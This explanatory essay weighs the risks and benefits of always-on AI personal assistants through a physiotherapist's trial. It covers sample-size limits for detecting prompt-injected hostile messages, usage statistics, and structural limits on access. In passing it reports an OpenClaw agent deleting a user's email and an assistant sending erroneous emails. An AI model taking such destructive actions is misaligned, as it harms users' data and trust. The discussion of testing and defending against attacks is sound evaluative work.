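An attacker chooses the message most likely to fool the assistant. If one message in 10,000 is hostile, a trial of 500 messages has only a 5% chance of including even one, so a trial without problems is almost no evidence that the assistant can resist attacks. The user has to rely on published tests of the model and limits on what the assistant can send.

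Rare situations cause a similar problem. One that arises once in 500 actions has a 37% chance of never appearing in a trial of that length. A mistake in one could also cost far more than $500, for instance if the assistant sends a cheerful offer of an earlier appointment to the family of a patient who has died. A trial that runs from February to April also won't include the Christmas closure. The difficult cases she invents can cover some of these situations, but not the ones she doesn't think of.

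Errors also come in groups. One misread calendar entry produced 12 wrong emails. If 500 actions came from only 50 separate readings of the calendar, she may have closer to 50 independent tests, which would raise the upper bound on the error rate from 0.6% to 6%.

Finally, the provider may change the model. The trial results then apply only to the old model, and a newer one isn't always better behaved, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra. The physiotherapist should keep about 30 of her difficult cases and rerun them after a change. Thirty runs without a failure would only put the upper bound on the failure rate near 10%, so this test would reveal a large deterioration but not a small one. If the provider doesn't announce model changes, she can rerun the cases every month.

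### Use is not the same as benefit

So far the trial has measured mistakes. She also needs to know whether the assistant helps, but most public evidence on that shows how many people use assistants.

Muse has the best figures. Mendes (2026), in *Meta’s Muse app tops 10 million US downloads in 40 days*, reported that it was only the 12th app to reach 10 million that quickly. Many of those users also came back, and the table shows the research firm Sensor Tower's estimates of the share of new users who returned after one week and after two. The figures for Muse's first weeks and its rivals come from Ammon News' *Meta’s Muse hits 10M US downloads in 40 days* (2026), and the later ones from the Chinese financial site 金融界's *机构：过去30天Muse全球日均下载量接近翻倍，全球覆盖超7亿用户* (2026).

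| | Muse, first weeks | Muse, by 4 December | Rival AI apps, average | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 7 days | 30% | 45% | 19% | 43% |
| After 14 days | 23% | 37% | 16% | 38% |

This is good evidence that Muse is more than a novelty for a large minority of the people who try it, but much weaker evidence that it saves them time. People return to Facebook about as often, and few would say it saves them time. Meta also spent an estimated 39% of its advertising budget on Muse in October, and Muse reportedly has prompts designed to draw users back. The improvement since September may come from a better product or from a different mix of users, as about 70% of recent downloads came from outside the United States.

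Usage figures can also understate the benefit. A few weeks after the launch, more than four million people used Muse in some way each week, but a little over three million gave it a prompt, according to internal figures in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. The other million or so may be the people Muse serves best, because it helps them without being asked, or they may only be opening notifications.

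OpenAI and Anthropic don't seem to have published comparable figures for dots or Duet. Download charts can't provide a figure for dots because they are part of ChatGPT. The number of Duet users depends on how quickly Anthropic admits people from its waiting list.

Reviewers say these assistants have helped them. In TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data*, Lance Ulanoff says that Muse found an important email he had missed, drafted a reply, edited it with him and sent it. Siegler writes that the assistants handle tedious jobs he would otherwise put off until too late, and that saving even five minutes per task, an illustrative figure, adds up. He thinks most people still have no idea what to do with these assistants.

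The autumn's products are at most three months old, so there can't be long-term reviews of them yet, but people have used OpenClaw for about a year. *Your AI agent will run your errands* (MK, 2026) describes a consultant in Bengaluru whose OpenClaw agent summarises the previous day's important emails. He is building another part to remind him about groceries before they spoil. Users of Hermes, a similar open-source agent, had collected 276 uses by May, including a trading bot that turned $100 into $216 in two days. Such lists show what people have tried but not what they kept using, and people whose bots lost money are less likely to add them.

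No controlled study seems to have measured the time saved by any of these assistants. The closest evidence comes from an older tool that worked only on request. In *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), Eleanor Dillon and colleagues analysed a six-month experiment that randomly gave Copilot to some of more than 6,000 workers at 56 companies. Those who used it spent half an hour less a week reading email, and nearly 40% of those with access used it regularly throughout. Today's assistants can do much more, but half an hour a week is a useful check on the physiotherapist's guess of at least 25 minutes a day.

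Her impression of how much time the assistant saves may be wrong. In 2025 the research group METR studied 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the gap between felt and measured time is a good reason to time the work.

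She can run her own small experiment over eight weeks, drawing lots to choose four weeks to keep the assistant on and four to pause it. Each day she times her paperwork, including the time spent checking the assistant, and lists the tasks she overlooked. If she overlooks 20 tasks in the weeks without it and nine in the weeks with it, the difference is probably, but only barely, too large to be chance.

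### Escaping the trade-off

Every configuration so far exchanges some risk or attention for more help. People disagree about whether that exchange is necessary.

Some expect better judgement to make this testing unnecessary. A trusted secretary can read everything and still rarely causes trouble, because she knows what to leave alone. Siegler found in early testing that Muse and dots already avoid being too pushy or too creepy, and Anthropic's automated check caught far more planted commands than people did. But users can't easily verify good judgement in rare cases, as the 500 slot offers show. People also give a better assistant more to do. If it makes a tenth as many errors per task but its user gives it ten times as many tasks, the total number of errors stays the same. Timing also remains hard. As Coco's best-scoring model learned to offer help more often, it also interrupted more often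 when the user needed nothing, up from 5% of such moments to 25%.

Supporters of local processing want to keep the data away from the provider. Shao and colleagues call this a principled privacy safeguard, and in their week-long study everything Coco observed stayed on the users' own computers. This would largely settle concerns about what a provider sees or keeps, but it does little to limit what the assistant does. Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent was running on her own Mac mini when it deleted her email. A local assistant can also send one patient's diagnosis to another patient.

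Structural limits, such as giving the assistant no login for patient records or no way to send data out, still hold in the attacks and rare cases that no trial can test. But people want an always-on assistant partly for tasks they didn't foresee, and fixed limits block some of those too. Each blocked task is a reason to make an exception, and after enough exceptions the limit restricts very little.

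Others would refuse these assistants because the benefits are largely unmeasured and the patients whose emails the assistant reads never agreed to it. Much of the help is also available without AI, from email filters, a shared calendar and bank alerts. But doing without an assistant has drawbacks too. The physiotherapist was overlooking 20 tasks a month before she installed one, and a tired person answering email at nine in the evening can also write to the wrong Anna. Even if she refuses an assistant, other people's assistants can still read the messages she sends.

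Structural limits come closest to avoiding the trade-off between usefulness and risk, because some of them take away almost nothing useful. The physiotherapist gave up very little when she kept the assistant out of the patient record system. But she answers questions about symptoms herself, because a useful answer needs the same information that would do the most harm if the wrong person got it.
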